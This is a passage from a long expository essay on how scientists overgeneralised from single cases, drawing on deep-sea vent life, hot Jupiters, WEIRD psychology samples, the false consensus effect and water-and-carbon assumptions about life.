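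Biologists needed nearly two years to mount their own expedition, which WHOI's *1979* describes. They found tubeworms eight feet tall with no mouth or gut, fed by bacteria living inside them. The microbiologist Holger Jannasch showed that vent bacteria use hydrogen sulphide from the hot water to turn carbon dioxide into organic matter. This process, called chemosynthesis, produces food at the vents as photosynthesis does in sunlight.

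In the 1880s the Russian microbiologist Sergei Winogradsky worked out that certain bacteria live by oxidising hydrogen sulphide, so WHOI overstates the surprise when it describes the vents' source of energy as one that nobody had thought of before. Biologists had known for ninety years that organisms could live this way, but they had not concluded that such microbes could feed crowds of large animals.

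People often describe the vents as independent of the Sun, and this also needs a correction. A simplified equation for chemosynthesis with hydrogen sulphide is

CO₂ + 4H₂S + O₂ → CH₂O + 4S + 3H₂O,

where CH₂O stands for organic matter. The oxygen on the left comes from seawater, and nearly all of it got there through photosynthesis near the surface. The clams and tubeworms also need oxygen, which they carry in haemoglobin, the same red molecule that carries it in human blood. If photosynthesis stopped, these animals would eventually die too.

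Some microbes at the vents do live without oxygen from photosynthesis. Methanogens get their energy by combining hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make methane (4H₂ + CO₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O), and other microbes combine hydrogen with sulphur. WHOI notes that the vents now guide the search for life on other worlds. They are a good precedent for microbes in a dark ocean under ice, such as Europa's, but a much weaker one for anything like a tubeworm, unless some other process supplies oxygen.

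In 2025 a team using the Chinese crewed submersible *Fendouzhe* reported chemosynthetic communities in the Kuril–Kamchatka and Aleutian trenches. Tubeworms and clams lived at depths of up to 9,533 metres, about 17 times the depth at which Forbes expected life to disappear. Their microbes use hydrogen sulphide and methane that seep from the sediment. The methane seems to come from other microbes that break down the buried remains of life from above, so sunlight contributes to the communities' fuel as well as their oxygen.

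Researchers have also had to correct conclusions they drew from the first few vents. The Galápagos springs reached only 23 °C, but in 1979 scientists found vents 1,800 miles away pouring out black fluid at 350 °C. Tubeworms are common at Pacific vents, whereas shrimp swarm at those in the middle of the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, vent animals recover after eruptions wipe them out, because larvae drift in from as far as 350 kilometres away. The biologist Lauren Mullineaux fears that people will assume vent animals in the western Pacific are just as resilient, though biologists know much less about that region and mining is more likely there.

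### Why astronomers put giant planets far out

Astronomers had a more careful argument for their mistake than Forbes had for his. Dawson and Johnson (2018), in *Origins of Hot Jupiters*, describe how theorists explained the Solar System, which was then their only example. Planets form in a disc of gas and dust around a young star. Beyond the snow line, the distance at which water freezes, ice is plentiful as well as rock. Large cores grow quickly there and pull in gas to become giants like Jupiter. Closer in, the cores stay small, and they collide and merge into planets like Earth only after the gas has gone.

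A modern version of the calculation shows why a giant should have trouble forming close to its star. A core grows by sweeping up the solid material in a ring along its orbit. The mass in that ring is its circumference times its width times the surface density of solids, Σ:

M = 2πa × ΔR × Σ.

Here *a* is the distance from the star, *R* is the distance over which the core's gravity dominates the star's, and Δ is the width of the ring in units of *R*, typically about 7. *R* is proportional to *a* and to the cube root of *M*, so solving for *M* gives a mass proportional to Σ^(3/2) × *a*³. Since *a*³ is proportional to the square of the orbital period *P*, the maximum core mass grows as *P*².

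For a three-day orbit in a plausible disc, Dawson and Johnson calculate that a core can reach only 0.005 Earth masses, about half the mass of the Moon. A core needs about 10 Earth masses to become a giant, which would require roughly 160 times as much solid material in the disc. Very far from the star the limit is higher, but cores grow so slowly that the gas, which lasts a few million years, runs out first. Giants form most easily at intermediate distances, such as Jupiter's.

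Astronomers still find it hard to explain how a giant planet could form right beside its star. But the calculation shows only where giants form. Astronomers also had to assume that giants stay there, which the nearly circular orbits of the Solar System seemed to justify. *Hot Jupiters* (Fortney, Dawson and Komacek, 2021) notes that theorists had suggested in the 1980s that a planet could migrate through the disc. Nobody had used this idea to predict giants on very small orbits.

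Theorists had also built the theory to explain the Solar System, so its success there was little evidence that it applied to other planetary systems. In Scientific American's *Who Really Discovered the First Exoplanet?*, the astronomer Joshua Winn recalls that his predecessors nevertheless regarded circular orbits, with small planets near the star and giants farther out, as inevitable.

### Struve's proposal

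Otto Struve of the University of California had noticed the missing premise in 1952. In a short paper, which Cosmic Reflections' *Otto Struve & Exoplanets, 1952* reprints, he wrote that he saw "no compelling reason" why planets could not be much closer to their stars than in the Solar System. He pointed out that many stars have another star very close by, so he was using evidence from double stars as well as from the only planetary system astronomers then knew.

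He then worked out how to find such a planet. A planet and its star both circle their common centre of mass, so the star moves back and forth as seen from Earth. The Doppler effect makes its light slightly bluer as it approaches and redder as it recedes. Struve imagined a planet at a fiftieth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, with a period of about one day. By Kepler's third law, the cube of a planet's speed is inversely proportional to its period. The Earth moves at 30 kilometres per second, so this planet would move at about 30 × 365^(1/3), or roughly 200 kilometres per second. If it had Jupiter's mass, about a thousandth of the Sun's, its star would move about a thousandth as fast, at 0.2 kilometres per second. Struve thought the best instruments of 1952 might just detect this.

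He added that some of these planets would pass in front of their stars and block about a fiftieth of the light, which astronomers could also measure. Astronomers have found most known planets with these two methods.

Part of Struve's reasoning started from a planet that another astronomer claimed to have found near the star 61 Cygni. That planet does not exist, as Centauri Dreams' *Otto Struve* (2024) explains. But his proposal did not depend on it, and a search would have been worthwhile anyway. Winn, quoted in Cosmic Reflections, says that the paper influenced none of the later pioneers of planet-hunting.

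### Latham's object

In 1988 the astronomer David Latham found that the star HD 114762 moved back and forth every 84 days, pulled by an object with at least 11 times the mass of Jupiter. In a 1989 paper, his team called the object a probable brown dwarf, something between a planet and a star, but said it might be a giant planet.

Few astronomers took the second possibility seriously. In NASA's *The Planet Hunter and the ‘Unseen Giant’*, Latham recalls three "strikes" against it. The object's orbit was elongated, and everyone was convinced that giant planets had circular orbits, as they do in the Solar System. It was about as close to its star as Mercury is to the Sun. It was also too heavy, since theorists could not explain how a planet could form with more than about twice Jupiter's mass.

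All three objections have since failed. Astronomers now know of many giant planets on small, elongated orbits, and they classify many objects of 10 to 20 Jupiter masses as planets. Latham's object therefore came to look like the first planet found around an ordinary star, and astronomers seemed to have rejected it out of prejudice. Winn told the story this way in Scientific American.

But the object is a star. The Doppler effect shows only motion towards or away from the observer, so it gives only a minimum mass for the companion. If we see the orbit almost face-on, most of the star's motion is across the sky, and the companion can be far heavier than that minimum. Winn (2022), in *Joint Constraints on Exoplanetary Orbits from Gaia DR3 and Doppler Data*, combined the Doppler measurements with precise measurements of the star's position from the Gaia space telescope. The orbit is only 3.6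 degrees from face-on, and the companion has 0.215 times the mass of the Sun, or about 225 times that of Jupiter. If orbits are oriented at random, only about 1 in 500 is so close to face-on.

The sceptics had reached the right conclusion for mostly bad reasons. A better argument came from Cochran and colleagues, who, according to Winn, noticed in 1991 that the star seemed to rotate unusually slowly for its type, as it would if we were looking down on its pole. If the companion circled the star's equator, its orbit would be nearly face-on too. This argument was weaker than it looked, because astronomers later found that the orbits of close-in giants can be strongly tilted relative to their stars' equators. But it was based on evidence about this particular star, whereas the three strikes were mainly about how little the companion resembled Jupiter.

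### A giant planet with a four-day year

In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz of the Geneva Observatory announced that the Sun-like star 51 Pegasi moved back and forth every 4.2 days, at about 50 metres per second. They had found a planet, 51 Pegasi b, with a minimum mass about half that of Jupiter and an orbit a twentieth the size of the Earth's. Mayor had co-authored Latham's paper and, as Latham remembers it, had insisted that the earlier object could not be a planet.

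Astronomers already knew of planets around a pulsar, the remnant of an exploded star, but treated them as oddities. A planet orbiting a Sun-like star was harder to dismiss. Some suspected that the signal from 51 Pegasi came from the star's surface swelling and shrinking. Other observers soon found more giant planets, which they called hot Jupiters, on similar orbits. In 1999 two teams saw one of these pass in front of its star, as Struve had predicted.

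Theorists still have not settled how hot Jupiters come to orbit so close to their stars. Some may form there, if enough solid material drifts inwards. Others may migrate inwards through the disc while it still has gas. Another planet's gravity may also throw a giant onto a long, narrow orbit, which the star's tides then shrink. Fortney and colleagues think more than one of these processes must occur.

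The NASA Exoplanet Archive listed 6,366 confirmed planets outside the Solar System on 11 September 2026, and IPAC's *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!* gives a newer total of 6,445.

### What the Solar System was a good guide to

Dawson and Johnson estimate that only 1% of Sun-like stars have a hot Jupiter. A guess in 1990 that a particular Sun-like star had no giant planet on a ten-day orbit would have been right 99 times out of 100. The Solar System was a fair guide to what is typical in this respect, but astronomers went wrong by also using it to judge what is possible.

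The Solar System may be unusual in having a Jupiter at all. According to Fortney and colleagues, hot Jupiters make up about a tenth of all giant planets. If 1% of Sun-like stars have a hot Jupiter, only about 10% have a giant planet that surveys can detect. The true figure is higher, because surveys miss many giants on long orbits.

The most common known planets are between Earth and Neptune in size, and the Solar System has none. Brown (2026), in *In about thirty years we have gone from knowing of no planets*, calls this the biggest surprise of the whole search. Nobody could have learned from the Solar System that such planets are common. 51 Pegasi b was a different kind of surprise because it is a hot Jupiter, a rare type of planet that astronomers had thought impossible.

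The word "known" matters here because planets smaller than Earth are harder to find. Selection effects also explain why hot Jupiters made up much of the early catalogue. A hot Jupiter moves its star faster than a distant giant of the same mass would, and astronomers can watch several of its orbits in a few weeks. It is also about 100 times more likely than a planet at Jupiter's distance to pass in front of its star as seen from Earth. An astronomer who took the first dozen discoveries as typical would have overgeneralised from the planets that were easiest to detect, only a few years after others had overgeneralised from the Solar System.

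### Searches that nobody made

Forbes generalised from many hauls in one sea, and the astronomers from one planetary system. Forbes made the larger error, because animals live almost everywhere on the deep-sea floor. He was wrong about what is typical there as well as what is possible. One star in a hundred has planets that break the astronomers' rule.

Both errors lasted because they made the searches that could have corrected them look pointless. It is hard to measure how much they delayed discovery, because there were other obstacles. Deep dredging needed a ship from the Admiralty and some luck with the weather. Planet-hunting had a bad reputation after decades of false discoveries, including a supposed planet of 61 Cygni. Even so, Winn thinks astronomers could probably have found 51 Pegasi b in the early 1960s. That may be optimistic, because the star moves at only a quarter of the speed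 Struve thought just detectable. But Tau Boötis, a star visible to the naked eye, has a hot Jupiter that moves it at more than 400 metres per second, twice Struve's figure.

In 1979 the Canadian astronomer Gordon Walker began a Doppler search with instruments that could have detected a hot Jupiter. He assumed that other systems resemble ours, in which Jupiter takes 12 years to orbit the Sun, so he planned to watch the same few stars for many years. The committee that allotted telescope time was unenthusiastic, and he could follow only about 20. If 1% of stars have a hot Jupiter, the chance of finding at least one among 20 stars is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). He would have needed about 230 stars for a 90% chance. If he and the committee had known that a few weeks per star could be enough, it would have made more sense to observe many more stars for a shorter time each.

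Some of the decisive observations came from people who had not set out to test the assumption. Sars was working for the fisheries, and the geologists on the *Knorr* were looking for hot springs. The *Lightning* did sail to test Forbes's idea, and Thomson had thought beforehand about what would count as proof. Naturalists could explain away a starfish on a rope, but not a lump of sea floor with sponges growing in it. Similarly, astronomers had many chances within a single season to check a signal that repeated every four days.

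Specialists in both fields already knew of the relevant process, but nobody had asked what else it would allow. Winogradsky had described bacteria that live on hydrogen sulphide ninety years before the *Knorr* sailed, and theorists had described planets migrating through discs fifteen years before the discovery of 51 Pegasi b. Struve knew of neither migration nor hot Jupiters, and he could not explain how a giant planet could end up so close to its star. He asked only whether anything ruled it out and whether existing telescopes could detect it. Being detectable would not have made such planets any more likely to exist, but it would have made searching for them easier.

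## Taking one's own culture as the model of humanity

Before 1995, astronomers had only the Solar System to generalise from, whereas psychologists have always been able to study many cultures. Yet most psychological claims about the human mind come from studies of people much like the researchers' own students. Later researchers could check those claims by studying people in other cultures.

### Who the subjects were

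In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) accused behavioural scientists of describing humanity on the basis of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Henrich and his colleagues relied on figures from the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, who had examined leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. Of the people studied, 68% lived in the United States and 96% in Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two-thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. The Michigan students who guessed about floridium and shreebles were a sample of this kind.

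Together these studies had many subjects, but almost all of them came from one kind of society. Testing more undergraduates from that society would not show whether the findings hold in others.

Henrich and colleagues accept that a narrow sample can sometimes support a claim about the whole species, either because there is good evidence that people vary little in the relevant respect or because the sample lies near the middle of the human range. But after reviewing experiments that compared societies, they concluded that WEIRD people often lie at one end of that range.

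Researchers have made the same mistake in studying bodies. *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* (Henrich, Blasi and colleagues, 2022) recounts how palaeoanthropologists called the high-arched feet of *Australopithecus*, an extinct relative of humans, "primitive", then decades later found the same features in living people who had grown up without hard-soled shoes.

One of the examples Henrich and colleagues gave in 2010 concerns anthropocentrism itself. Young children in American cities reason about other living things by comparing them with humans. They are more likely to assume that a fact about humans applies to bugs than that a fact about bugs applies to bees, even though they know that bugs and bees are more alike. Psychologists built an influential theory of child development on this pattern. But the pattern did not appear among children in rural Native American communities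 in Wisconsin or among Yukatek Maya children in Mexico, who grow up around many plants and animals. Henrich and colleagues suggest that city children reason from humans because they know no other animal well. If so, this form of anthropocentrism partly results from having only one familiar example, and it may be avoidable.

### Dividing money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, two anonymous people play once for real money. The proposer offers the responder part of a sum. Each keeps their share if the responder accepts; otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any offer above zero, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer as little as possible.

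Students in the United States, Europe and Asia play quite differently, usually offering between 40% and 50% as proposers and often refusing less than about 30% as responders. By the mid-1990s some researchers saw these results as evidence of universal, evolved human motives. In 2000 Martin Nowak and two colleagues modelled how behaviour in the game would evolve. Their model matched the students' behaviour only when players could learn how their partners had treated others. They concluded that people have an evolved sense of fairness, suited to a world in which reputation matters.

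Experimenters had found similar results in many countries, which seemed to support this conclusion, but nearly all their players were university students. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) point out in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* that the results could have been similar because people are alike everywhere or because students are.

A team of anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports mean offers ranging from 26% of the stake among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga responders almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there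 puts the recipient in the giver's debt.

Pure self-interest did not explain behaviour in any of the fifteen societies. The students' behaviour had correctly suggested this, but it was a poor guide to what people elsewhere offer and refuse. According to *In Search of Homo Economicus*, people cooperated more in societies where they traded more in markets and where cooperation brought greater benefits in daily life. In a second round of experiments, members of a world religion also made higher offers, and people in larger communities were more willing to punish low ones. Henrich and colleagues suspect that students in these games follow norms for dealing with money and strangers that arose after agriculture began.

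They also imagine that Nowak and his colleagues had been Tsimane, from the Bolivian Amazon, and had worked only with Tsimane data. Tsimane make low offers and seldom refuse them, so the first version of the model would have fitted the data and nobody would have added reputation to it. The narrow sample had therefore influenced the theory as well as the data.

The claim that Westerners lie at the extreme needs some care, because typical student offers fall inside the range from 26% to 58%. The second round supports it better, since American adults made the second-highest offers in the ultimatum game and the highest in a version where the responder cannot refuse.

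Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, doubt that the differences are deep. They suggest that people in different societies may understand the game differently. One player may treat the money as a windfall to share, for example, and another as the proposer's property, so two people with the same sense of fairness could make very different offers. A universal sense of fairness therefore remains possible, but the original argument for one still fails because it depended on everyone making similar offers.

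### An illusion that may be universal

Henrich and colleagues began their review with a case that seemed even more striking, the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines of equal length end in pairs of short fins, and the line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back like arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues showed the figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. American students saw the two lines as equal only when the one with arrowheads was about a fifth longer. The illusion was too weak to detect among San foragers of the Kalahari.

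Segall's team suggested that people learn the illusion from carpentered rooms and buildings. A line with outward fins resembles the far corner of a room, and a line with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building. People who grow up among such corners may learn to see the line with fins as farther away and therefore longer. Henrich and colleagues called the illusion a by-product of culture and asked which psychological processes anyone could assume were universal if even vision varied.

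In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this account is "almost certainly false". Experimenters trained guppies to swim towards the longer of two lines for food. When shown the Müller-Lyer figure, the guppies chose the line that looks longer to people, although the fish had grown up in a tank with gravel and plants. Pigeons, parakeets and capuchin monkeys also see the illusion. It works with curves or dots in place of straight fins, and blindfolded people feel it when they trace raised lines with a finger. People blind from birth feel it at least as strongly as others do.

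Other evidence comes from nine children in northern India, aged 8 to 16, who had been blind with cataracts since early infancy. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children within hours of removing the eyepatch. All nine saw the illusion in every version of the figure. Henrich and colleagues had already objected that the sample was tiny, the measure crude, and the children's earlier sight uncertain. Amir and Firestone reply that nine children guessing at random would all choose the expected line only once in 512 times (2⁹), and that these children chose it in several trials each. As for earlier sight, some of the blind people in the touch experiments had never been able to detect even light.

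Amir and Firestone then went back to Segall's own records, which fit the carpentry theory poorly.

| Group | Buildings | Strength of the illusion |
|---|---|---|
| Students near Chicago | Rectangular | Strongest |
| Zulu, South Africa | Mostly round huts | Slightly above average |
| Ijaw, Niger Delta | Almost perfectly rectangular houses | Below average |
| Bété, Ivory Coast | Rectangular houses, doors and windows | Among the three weakest |
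| Mine labourers, Johannesburg | A gold mine; some came from areas with rectangular houses | Among the three weakest |
| San, Kalahari | Curved windbreaks | Not detectable |

Segall's team had also discarded many people's answers, in some groups more than half. Some people were excluded because they chose the line favoured by the illusion every time. With everyone included, the Zulu score came closer to the Western ones. Interpreters translated the instructions, and one experimenter admitted feeling an urge to make people reconsider unexpected answers. Sixty years earlier, W. H. R. Rivers had found that the illusion was strongest among the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in thatched huts in the jungles of India, and weaker among English people.

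The evidence from the fish and the children makes it very unlikely that carpentry *creates* the illusion. It does not show that the illusion is equally strong in everyone, and surroundings could still strengthen or weaken it. Amir and Firestone argue against this more modest claim by citing the poor quality of the old data and a study of photographs with laser-measured distances. In natural scenes, shapes like the line with outward fins tended to come from longer objects, just as the illusion suggests, and adding buildings made no difference. New experiments with careful translation could settle how much people vary.

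Ivan Kroupin, a co-author of the 2022 paper, and his colleagues have replied with evidence about other illusions. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* reports large differences between people in Britain and the United States, people in a Namibian town, and people in rural Namibian villages in how they see illusions that psychologists had assumed to be universal. One is the Coffer illusion, a pattern in which viewers can see either rectangles or circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of the British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first, while 96% of the Himba participants from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first.

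This is good evidence that vision varies in some way, but it does not restore the old claim about the Müller-Lyer figure, because both shapes really are in the Coffer pattern and neither group is misjudging a length. In *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, Amir and Pitt (2026) distinguish cases where culture favours one mental process but people keep the alternatives from cases where people lose them for good. The Coffer percentages cannot show which has happened, because they group people who saw the second shape later with people who never saw it.

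The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, in *keep cognitive psychology weird*, concludes that WEIRD samples may be adequate for studying basic processes such as attention and perception, though not social behaviour. That is a reasonable guess, but the Coffer results suggest it may not hold for all of vision. Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* describes a comparison of Americans and Chinese with more mixed results. The two groups did not differ much on a size illusion, but the Chinese participants said more about the background when describing pictures.

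Psychologists had generalised about fairness and about the Müller-Lyer illusion from the same kind of student. They were wrong about what people offer in the ultimatum game and may well have been right about the illusion, but they could not have learned this from the student data. Their critics then generalised in a similar way, from one illusion to doubts about psychology as a whole.

### Projecting from oneself

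People also generalise from an even narrower sample, themselves. *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977) reports four studies in which people tended to think their own responses were more common than people who responded differently thought they were. In one study, researchers asked students to walk around campus carrying a large sign. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought a clear majority of other students would make the same choice they had, according to SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Participants also thought that responses unlike their own revealed more about a person's character.

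FORRT's *False Consensus Effect* reports that a 1985 review of many experiments found no sign that the effect is larger when people choose first and estimate afterwards. It should be larger in that order if people give such estimates to make their own choices look normal. A better-supported explanation, similar to Baumard and Sperber's point about the ultimatum game, is that people interpret the options differently without realising it. A student who imagines the walk with the sign as a joke may not realise that others imagine a humiliation. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects when the options left more room for interpretation.

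Stephen Hoch in 1987 and Robyn Dawes in 1989 objected to calling the false consensus effect a mistake. Each of us belongs to the population we are estimating, so our own response is evidence about it. Hoch found that many people would have predicted others' opinions more accurately if they had relied more on their own.

A simple calculation shows how much one's own case can count for. Suppose someone has no idea what share *p* of a population holds a certain view, and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is a uniform prior probability, and the expected share is 1/2. The person then notices that they hold the view themselves. If they are a random member of the population, the chance of this was *p*, so each possible share gains or loses weight in proportion to *p*. The posterior probability density is 2*p*, where the 2 makes the total equal 1. The new expected share is

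∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, someone who does not hold the view should expect that 1/3 of people hold it. Two sensible people on opposite sides, with no other information, should therefore give estimates 33 percentage points apart, and each should expect to be in the majority. The students' opposite predictions about the sign do not by themselves show bias.

The answer depends on the uniform prior. If the person had been sure that either everyone holds the view or nobody does, as with the melting point of an element, their own view would have raised the expected share from 1/2 to 1. If they had known that exactly half the population holds it, the expected share would have stayed at 1/2.

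It also assumes that the person has no other evidence. Suppose they have asked ten random people, of whom three hold the view. With a uniform prior, if *k* out of *n* people hold a view, the expected share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If they include themselves in the count, someone who holds the view should expect a share of 5/13, or 38%, and someone who does not should expect 4/13, or 31%. The justified gap falls from 33 points to 8 because their own answer is only one of eleven.

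People do not seem to adjust in this way. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked people how many others would agree with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire. The bias persisted even among people who had learned about it, been told how many others actually agreed, or both. Krueger and Clement conclude that people give their own case too much weight and only appear to reason statistically.

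The calculation also fails when the person comes from a different population from the one they are estimating. This limits what human values can show about distant minds, and it weakened SETI arguments that took their theories of social progress from one society. Suppose 900 of 1,000 American students favour an equal split, and there is an even chance that the share in humanity as a whole is the same. If it isn't, the students' answers are no guide to humanity's, and the expected share is 50%. The estimate for humanity is then ½ × 90% + ½ × 50% = 70%. It would still be 70% if a million more students answered in the same proportion, but answers from a few Machiguenga villages could change it considerably.

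## Whether life must be based on water and carbon

All known life uses water and carbon. No discovery has overturned the belief that life needs water, though lists of overturned assumptions often include it. But the inference from "all known life" to "all possible life" has weakened. Some of the arguments for water depend on conditions on Earth, and recent experiments show that concentrated sulfuric acid, which chemists had dismissed as an alternative to water, leaves many of life's building blocks intact.

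Biologists have no second biosphere to compare with ours, whereas psychologists who doubted that people everywhere play the ultimatum game alike could ask the Machiguenga to play it. But biologists can still test parts of the inference that life must be based on water and carbon by studying many other liquids and elements in a laboratory.

### The chemical arguments

A carbon atom can form strong bonds with up to four other atoms, including other carbon atoms, so carbon can make long chains, branches and rings. It also bonds readily with hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, which gives it a huge variety of compounds. Many of these last for years at ordinary temperatures, yet cells can take them apart and rebuild them.

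Silicon is the usual suggestion for a replacement for carbon. It sits below carbon in the periodic table and also forms four bonds. But silicon combines with oxygen to make quartz and other minerals, whereas carbon and oxygen make carbon dioxide, a gas that organisms can absorb from air or water. Some organisms build shells from silica, but all life on Earth builds its working molecules from carbon, even though Earth's crust contains far more silicon. Life here therefore did not simply use the more plentiful element.

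Water is made of hydrogen and oxygen, the first and third most abundant elements in the universe. Bains, Petkowski and Seager (2024), in *Alternative solvents for life*, describe it as by far the most common liquid on the rocky bodies of the Solar System, apart from molten rock. It dissolves salts, sugars and many other molecules that cells need, but not oils. Fatty molecules in water therefore gather into membranes, and proteins fold with their oily parts inside. Water also takes part in many of the reactions that keep cells alive.

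Carbon chauvinism is the assumption that all life must use carbon. Planet Pailly's *Sciency Words A to Z*, a blog series about scientific terms, credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with coining the phrase and cites a 1973 interview in which he also spoke of water chauvinism. In a passage from *Cosmos* (1980), which Quotewise reproduces, Sagan called himself "reluctantly, a self-confessed carbon chauvinist", because carbon is abundant and makes complex molecules. He also favoured water, as a good solvent that stays liquid over a wide range of temperatures, but wondered whether he was fond of these materials because he was made of them.

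In *Carl Sagan's cosmic connection*, a reissue of his 1973 book, Sagan (2000) says that a molecular system can be called "alive" if it can replicate, mutate and replicate its mutations. This definition does not require carbon or any other particular element. Sagan based his preference for carbon on chemistry, and his suspicion about his own motives does not show that the chemistry is wrong.

Some of the arguments for water, however, depend on conditions on Earth. A wide liquid range is useful here because surface temperatures vary by about 100 degrees, but on Saturn's moon Titan they vary by only about four. Another argument is that water takes a lot of heat to warm, which evens out the climate. Bains and colleagues point out that this is unnecessary on Venus, where a thick atmosphere keeps day and night at nearly the same temperature. The argument from what water dissolves does not depend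 on climate.

The case against silicon also partly assumes that life uses water. Silanes, which are compounds of silicon and hydrogen, break down in water but are stable in liquid ammonia. The fact that silicon's compounds react with water therefore rules it out only for life in water.

### The report on "weird life"

The US National Research Council's *The Limits of Organic Life in Planetary Systems* (2007) tried to separate what life needs from what Earth's life happens to use. NASA had asked the council what scientists could say about the limits of life and how missions might recognise alien organisms. The council's committee listed four requirements, starting with the most certain:

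1. a source of usable energy, or more exactly a thermodynamic disequilibrium, such as a difference in temperature or a mixture of chemicals that can still react;
2. an environment in which covalent bonds last, especially those between carbon, hydrogen and other atoms;
3. a liquid;
4. a molecular system capable of Darwinian evolution.

Carbon appears in the second requirement only after the word "especially", and water does not appear. The committee found no compelling reason to restrict life to water, even if life has to use carbon. It was more doubtful about silicon. Chemists can make large molecules with silicon, but there were few ideas about how such molecules could arise on their own and support a biosphere.

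The committee warned against "terracentricity", the tendency to treat Earth's life as the model for all life, and remarked that people struggle to imagine anything truly different from what they know. To counter this, it started from familiar organisms and moved outwards step by step. It first asked whether any place on Earth has usable energy that familiar biochemistry cannot exploit. The answer was a slightly qualified no. Wherever there is enough energy and water, there is life, and all of it seems to descend from our own ancestor.

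This may be weaker evidence against other biochemistries than it looks. The committee added that biologists might not have recognised life with a different ancestry. Many of their tests look for DNA or other familiar molecules, so they would miss an organism without them, just as the search method limited what could be found in the case of the musky in deep water.

A panel studying what it called "weird life" concluded that "life is possible in forms different from those on Earth" (quoted in The New York Times, 2007). That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The panel had evidence that synthetic molecules can support genetics and evolution in a laboratory, and that useful reactions can occur in liquids other than water. These findings show that parts of a different biochemistry work, but nobody had combined them into an organism.

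### The arsenic bacterium

One of the committee's recommendations was to search places short of phosphorus for organisms that could use arsenic instead. Phosphorus, in the form of phosphate, links the units of DNA. Arsenic is directly below phosphorus in the periodic table and forms a similar compound, arsenate, which is poisonous partly because cells mistake it for phosphate.

In December 2010 the journal *Science* published a claim that a bacterium had substituted arsenic for phosphorus. Felisa Wolfe-Simon and her colleagues had taken the strain, GFAJ-1, from California's salty, arsenic-rich Mono Lake. According to Chemistry World, they grew it in a culture with plenty of arsenic but no phosphorus, then detected arsenate that they believed was associated with its DNA. NASA announced a press conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life, and people online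 speculated that the agency had discovered aliens.

Even if the claim had been right, GFAJ-1 would have shown only that one more element was replaceable. It would still have been a carbon-based organism living in water and related to other bacteria.

The team had not purified the DNA thoroughly, so the arsenic could have come from something else in the sample. The biologist David Sanders says in Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) that the arsenate also contained phosphate, which would have supplied the phosphorus the bacteria supposedly lacked. DNA held together by arsenic should also fall apart quickly, because water breaks the bonds in an arsenate link far faster than those in a phosphate link.

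In 2012 two teams tried and failed to reproduce the result. They found that GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic but does not build it into its DNA. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, the studies suggested the microbe was merely very good at locking arsenic away inside itself.

*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Its editors said they had found no fraud but now also retract papers whose experiments do not support their main conclusions. In a blog post, they gave contamination as the reason. Most of the paper's authors objected. One, Ariel Anbar, told Retraction Watch that they had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the dispute was about how to interpret sound data. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why they had not used the years since to do the obvious experiments.

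Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) calls the retraction a controversial precedent, but the controversy is mainly about when journals should withdraw papers. The evidence on arsenic has been against the claim since 2012. The search was reasonable, and the claim was specific enough for other laboratories to check by purifying the DNA and looking for arsenic.

### Four criteria for a solvent

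Bains, Petkowski and Seager applied the same kind of checking to water. They asked what a liquid would have to do for living things and then judged a range of liquids by those criteria. Life needs some dense fluid because molecules hardly move in a solid, and a gas cannot carry large ones such as proteins. The four criteria are:

- **Occurrence.** The liquid must exist on or near the surface of a rocky planet or moon, or in its clouds, and last for geological time.
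- **Solvation.** It must dissolve a wide range of molecules but not all of them, since a cell's membranes and supports must not dissolve.
- **Solute stability.** A varied set of molecules must survive in it, some for minutes and others for years.
- **Chemical functionality.** It should be able to take part in the reactions of life as well as providing a place for them.

The table gives their verdicts on five liquids. They judged methane together with other very cold liquids, ethane and nitrogen.

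| Liquid | Occurrence | Solvation | Solute stability | Chemical functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concentrated sulfuric acid | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Ammonia | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liquid carbon dioxide | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Liquid methane | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Water predictably meets the criteria, because they come from what water does for life on Earth. Bains and colleagues acknowledge that they treat Earth's life as representative because there is no other example. They also acknowledge that the fourth criterion does not follow from physics. Life on Earth already uses carrier molecules to move electrons and some chemical groups that water cannot carry. Life in an unreactive liquid might just need more of these carriers, so Bains and colleagues give this criterion less weight than the others.

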